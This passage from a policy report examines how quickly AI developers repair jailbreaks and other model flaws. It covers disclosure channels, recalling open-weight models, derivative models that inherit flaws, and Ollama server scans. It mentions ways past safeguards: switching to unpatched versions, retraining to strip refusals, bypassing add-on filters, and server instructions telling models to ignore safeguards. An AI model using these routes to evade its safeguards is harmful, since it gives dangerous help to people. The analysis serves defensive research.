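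A curve of this kind could also have a long tail. Businesses may stay on an older version because they have tested their own software with it. The June order left Anthropic's other models in service, and the company's comparison that month included five older Claude models. Distribution through other companies' clouds can add a delay. When Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait longer. This delay was harmless because those customers had no access to the model in the meantime. But if a developer repaired a model without suspending it, the same delay could leave the unrepaired version running on the partners' servers.

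An unrepaired version that handles few requests can still matter a lot, because an attacker can choose which version to use. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time. The developer repairs the version that handles 90 percent of requests, cutting the success rate there to 1 percent, but leaves an older version handling the other 10 percent. The average success rate over all requests falls from 50 to 5.9 percent, yet an attacker who switches to the older version still succeeds half the time. Each patched machine running ordinary software is one fewer target, but most of the benefit of fixing a jailbreak arrives only when the last easily available version has the fix, unless the older model is too weak to give dangerous help.

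### Unanswered reports and promised repair times

All these measures start when the developer learns of a flaw, but researchers often have no good way to report one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, researchers had to be admitted to a reward programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone and lets researchers publish at an agreed time. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they had.

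In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, including redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One case does not show how often reports go unanswered. But Gleave, whose non-profit FAR.AI tests models for several developers, describes a milder problem even when testers have good contacts at a developer. He says developers listen, but dispute the severity, set their own timetable and do not promise to act.

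When Google launched a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025, it said the programme was the wrong format for problems with a model's content and asked people to report them from within its products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's reason, that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and respond that some techniques let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer, and no guarantee of a response.

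The evidence above supports part of each position. Anthropic blocked one reported technique within weeks, while UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in every model it tested. Google is probably right that the general weakness will take years to fix. A proper channel for reports is still worth having, because a developer can block a particular dangerous technique much sooner if someone reports it.

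Developers have published few promises about repair time. In the clearest, from June 2026, Anthropic said that for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The promise includes no deadline for finishing the work, and it applies only after Anthropic has made its own assessment. A draft scale that Anthropic published soon afterwards rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4 but sets no repair deadlines. It allows a higher rating when a flaw will take a long time to patch.

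Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, rate them by a common standard and publish how long flaws in each model take to fix. These figures would have to include reports that are still open. Otherwise, a developer that fixed three jailbreaks in a day each and ignored thirty others would have a median repair time of one day.

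## Repairing a model whose weights have been released

When someone finds a flaw in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version and delete the old files from its own page. Copies already downloaded keep the flaw until their holders replace them, and the developer cannot switch them off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, released with two open-weight models in August 2025, warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past refusals or to do harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor "revoke access".

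Repairing managed software also depends on its users, but it is easier because a company's security staff can list which versions are installed, many programs download their own updates, and some makers can disable a copy remotely. An open-weight model is a set of files that runs without contact with the developer, and nobody has a full list of who holds it.

The software that runs these models is easier to track than the model files, which are harder for a scanner to identify once someone has renamed, compressed or retrained them. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, had a flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory, including other users' conversations. According to NewMaxx (2026), Ollama's makers fixed it in version 0.17.1 in February 2026 but did not identify it as a security update in the release notes, so many operators never realised they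 should upgrade. When the security company Cyera published the flaw in May, it estimated that 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. An analyst could use a scanner that reads version numbers to count how many still needed the fix, then work out a half-life much as Eschelbeck did.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing AI models. Stanford researchers had found that its training data included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse, and people were using the model to make more. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) cites more than six million downloads in the preceding month, though one user can download a model many times. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer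 maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

After Runway's page for Stable Diffusion v1-5 disappeared from Hugging Face, the model remained available on Civitai, another sharing site, along with hundreds of derivative models. It also returned to Hugging Face under other names. In aki0327's forum post *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user complained about the missing page, and someone replied with the address of a repository that had the same content. Another copy is labelled as a mirror of Runway's in flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*.

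The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, says that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the barrier was low even for casual users, because one forum post was enough to find a copy.

People who have copies of a model sometimes organise to keep it available. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people and gave uploaders a short notice period before removing the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The notice period probably helped them do this.

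### Derivative models and inherited flaws

Deleting the original does not change the models that other people have built from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling family trees of models fine-tuned (trained further) from one another. A derivative model usually inherits its parent's flaws. If the developer corrects the parent, someone still has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version or repair the derivative separately. A compressed copy is easier to replace, because its maker only has to compress the corrected version.

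Repairs are also less durable than flaws. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A derivative built from a corrected model may therefore lose the correction. Many derivatives may never be rebuilt from the corrected model, because their makers no longer maintain them. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that maintenance on Hugging Face is mostly managing data and descriptions, and that changes to the weights become relatively rarer as a model ages.

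Ordinary software has a similar problem when programs are built from shared components. Java programmers share such components, called libraries, through a system called Maven. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) traced 1,861 vulnerabilities through more than half a million libraries. Only 9 percent of the vulnerabilities were absent from the latest versions of all downstream libraries, and 59 percent still affected more than half of the downstream libraries.

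The best-known case was Log4Shell, a flaw in a popular logging library that became public in 2021. The library's maintainers patched it quickly, but the share of affected downstream libraries took 308 days to halve, ten times as long as Eschelbeck's 30 days. Fifteen months after disclosure, programmers were still releasing new versions that contained the flaw. In 94 percent of these versions, the flaw came in through an intermediate library. Nearly all Maven libraries name one particular version of each component they need, so they keep using the old version until somebody edits the entry. A derivative model has no such entry to edit, because the old weights are part of the new file.

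Model families seem to be shallower than chains of software libraries, so a fix for a popular model would have fewer intermediaries to pass through, although each maker would have more work to do. In *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central*, Ul Haq, Wang and Allison (2025) found that only 1 percent of about four million library releases had a vulnerability of their own, while 46.8 percent inherited one. Flawed libraries had on average eight times as many second-level users as direct users. By contrast, 7 percent of Hugging Face downloads go to models at least two derivations from an original, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

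### Who wants the fix

Ul Haq and colleagues also found that programmers tend to prefer library versions without known flaws, as expected, since a flawed library endangers their own programs. People running a model that writes insecure code or has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, should likewise prefer a repaired version, because they are the likely victims. A survey of holders could therefore in principle measure a half-life.

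Some model files run malicious code on the computer that loads them. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four malicious models found in circulation, one of which gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the report. Amazon's cloud service also acted against the server the attacker used to send commands, which may have protected people who had already downloaded the file. Few other flaws in released models can be made harmless remotely.

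A weak safeguard is different, because it lets the user harm other people. Someone who wants that kind of help may prefer the flawed copy. A simple curve illustrates the effect:

S(t) = (1 − w) + w × 2^(−t/h).

Here w is the share of holders who would ever update, and h is the half-life among those holders. This is the earlier decay formula with a floor, but the floor now consists of people who don't want the fix instead of forgotten machines. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume h is 30 days.

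| Share who would ever update | Time until half of all copies are fixed | Copies still flawed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 days | 10% |
| 60% | 78 days | 40% |
| 40% | Never | 60% |

If w is below one half, the curve never reaches 50 percent even though the willing holders update as quickly as Eschelbeck's customers did, so the flaw has no half-life. The formula also assumes a fixed number of copies, but the number of flawed copies can grow if unwilling holders pass theirs on.

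The value of w depends on the holders as well as the flaw. A company that uses an open-weight model to answer customers' questions would probably install a better safeguard, because it does not want the model to give dangerous advice, but a person who chose the model for its weak safeguards would not.

Many people want models without safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other users had published 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. The counts are approximate, because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked a sample by hand. Makers published about 89 originals a month until an easy-to-use tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards, an increase too large to be a sorting error. People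 who seek out these models would not want a fix that restored the safeguards.

10a Labs argue that removing an original hardly affects supply, because the copies sit under other accounts and on other sites. A hosting site could have more effect by targeting the accounts that make the most copies, since by 10a Labs' figures three accounts had made 52 percent of the compressed copies. One of those accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. The data were collected before then, so they can't be used to tell how many of its models survived elsewhere.

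### What internet scans can count

The closest equivalent to Eschelbeck's scans is a survey of Ollama servers by Censys, a company that maps the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the survey found 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the survey covers only servers that someone has opened to the internet. Eschelbeck's first scans also missed internal systems.

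The set of servers also changed over time. Thirty-six percent appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. As with Qualys' counts, a server may disappear without having been repaired, and counting every disappearance as a repair would make the half-life look far too short.

Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families by every measure the researchers used. This suggests lasting use of the same few families, but one cannot tell from a family name whether a particular copy has a given flaw. SentinelLABS warns that one vulnerability in a common format could affect a large part of these servers at once. Because use is so concentrated, one corrected model could also serve many owners, if they installed it.

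The scans give no usable estimate of w. At least 201 servers, about one in 900, used standard instructions that explicitly told the model to ignore its safeguards. This low count does not establish that most owners would accept a safer version, because the researchers could see only some of the instructions, and a model whose safeguards someone has already removed needs no such instructions. A flaw could still damage many owners' own systems, because almost half of the servers advertised the ability to use tools, such as running code or contacting other software.

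### Whether release is irreversible

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks of open-weight models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" once the weights are released. Nobody can recall every copy of the weights, but the harm is easier to reverse than the release because people other than the developer can also repair the model.

Anyone with the weights can study a flaw, retrain the model and publish the result, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw in a hosted model can only report it and wait for the developer to fix it. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, cite arguments that openness exposes flaws and gets them patched sooner. They add that this depends on outsiders having the skills and coordination to act.

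Researchers have also tried to make repairs small enough to distribute like software patches. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a prefix of 50 vectors that the user's computer places in front of every input. They first trained the prefix to imitate a safer model's answers. Further training then taught the patched model to prefer those answers to its own earlier ones. The prefix added only 0.003 percent to the size of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

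On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the patch cut the toxicity score by 69 percent. A conventional add-on with 200 times as many parameters cut the score by 73 percent but added 24 percent to the cost of running the model, compared with 2.5 percent for the patch. Averaging a toxicity patch with one for gender bias, however, left the rate of toxic output at 100 percent, the same as with no patch. Training a single patch on both problems in turn lowered the rate to 58 percent, compared with 43 percent for the toxicity patch alone.

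A developer could send out such a patch between major releases. Arif and colleagues showed that outsiders can build one without the developer's help, but did not test whether anyone would install it. Because the patch does not change the weights, a user who dislikes it can leave it off.

Filters have the same limit. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open-weight model that operators can use to check content against a safety policy. A company can put it in front of a flawed model to protect its customers without waiting for a corrected version. Tse and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can trivially bypass an add-on filter, though it still helps to prevent accidents and deter unskilled attackers. In the formula, patches and filters can shorten h for willing holders, but they do little to raise w.

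Old models also lose users as better ones appear. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, ZXC172 offers an archived copy of that model and notes that it is several generations out of date. Falling use reduces the number of people who meet a flaw by accident, and an old model may add little to what an attacker can already do with a newer one. But falling use doesn't repair the flaw, because every remaining copy works as before. Ordinary users are also likely to leave first, so people who want the flaw may make up a growing share of those who remain. An analyst who tracked only downloads could mistake the decline in use for a survival curve approaching zero.

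### Measures before release

Developers of open-weight models have more reason to deal with flaws before release, because later repairs reach only the users who choose to install them. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training. Methods that try to make a finished model forget what it knows have done much worse. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the forgetting.

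Filtering has limits too, because a model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt or through a search tool. Tse and colleagues report that filtering causes no loss on unrelated tasks, but the safety report warns that useful abilities may suffer. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by Thinking Machines, which developed the open-weight model Inkling, suggests that filtering may work best in biology, where much of the knowledge comes from particular experiments whose results a model cannot easily work out for itself. The company regards this as an open question, because a capable model might reconstruct what the filter removed.

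A developer can also test the model as an attacker would use it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to maximise its dangerous capabilities (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*). Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them no more capable in dangerous fields than open-weight models already available. This comparison supports the decision to release Inkling, but it depends on what others have already released. According to the safety report, a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the last, can add up to a large one.

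Staged access gives the developer time to find flaws while it can still repair them for everyone. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines proposes a further stage in which customers can fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can then watch for misuse and withdraw access, and it may discover which safeguards fail under retraining before anyone can download the weights.
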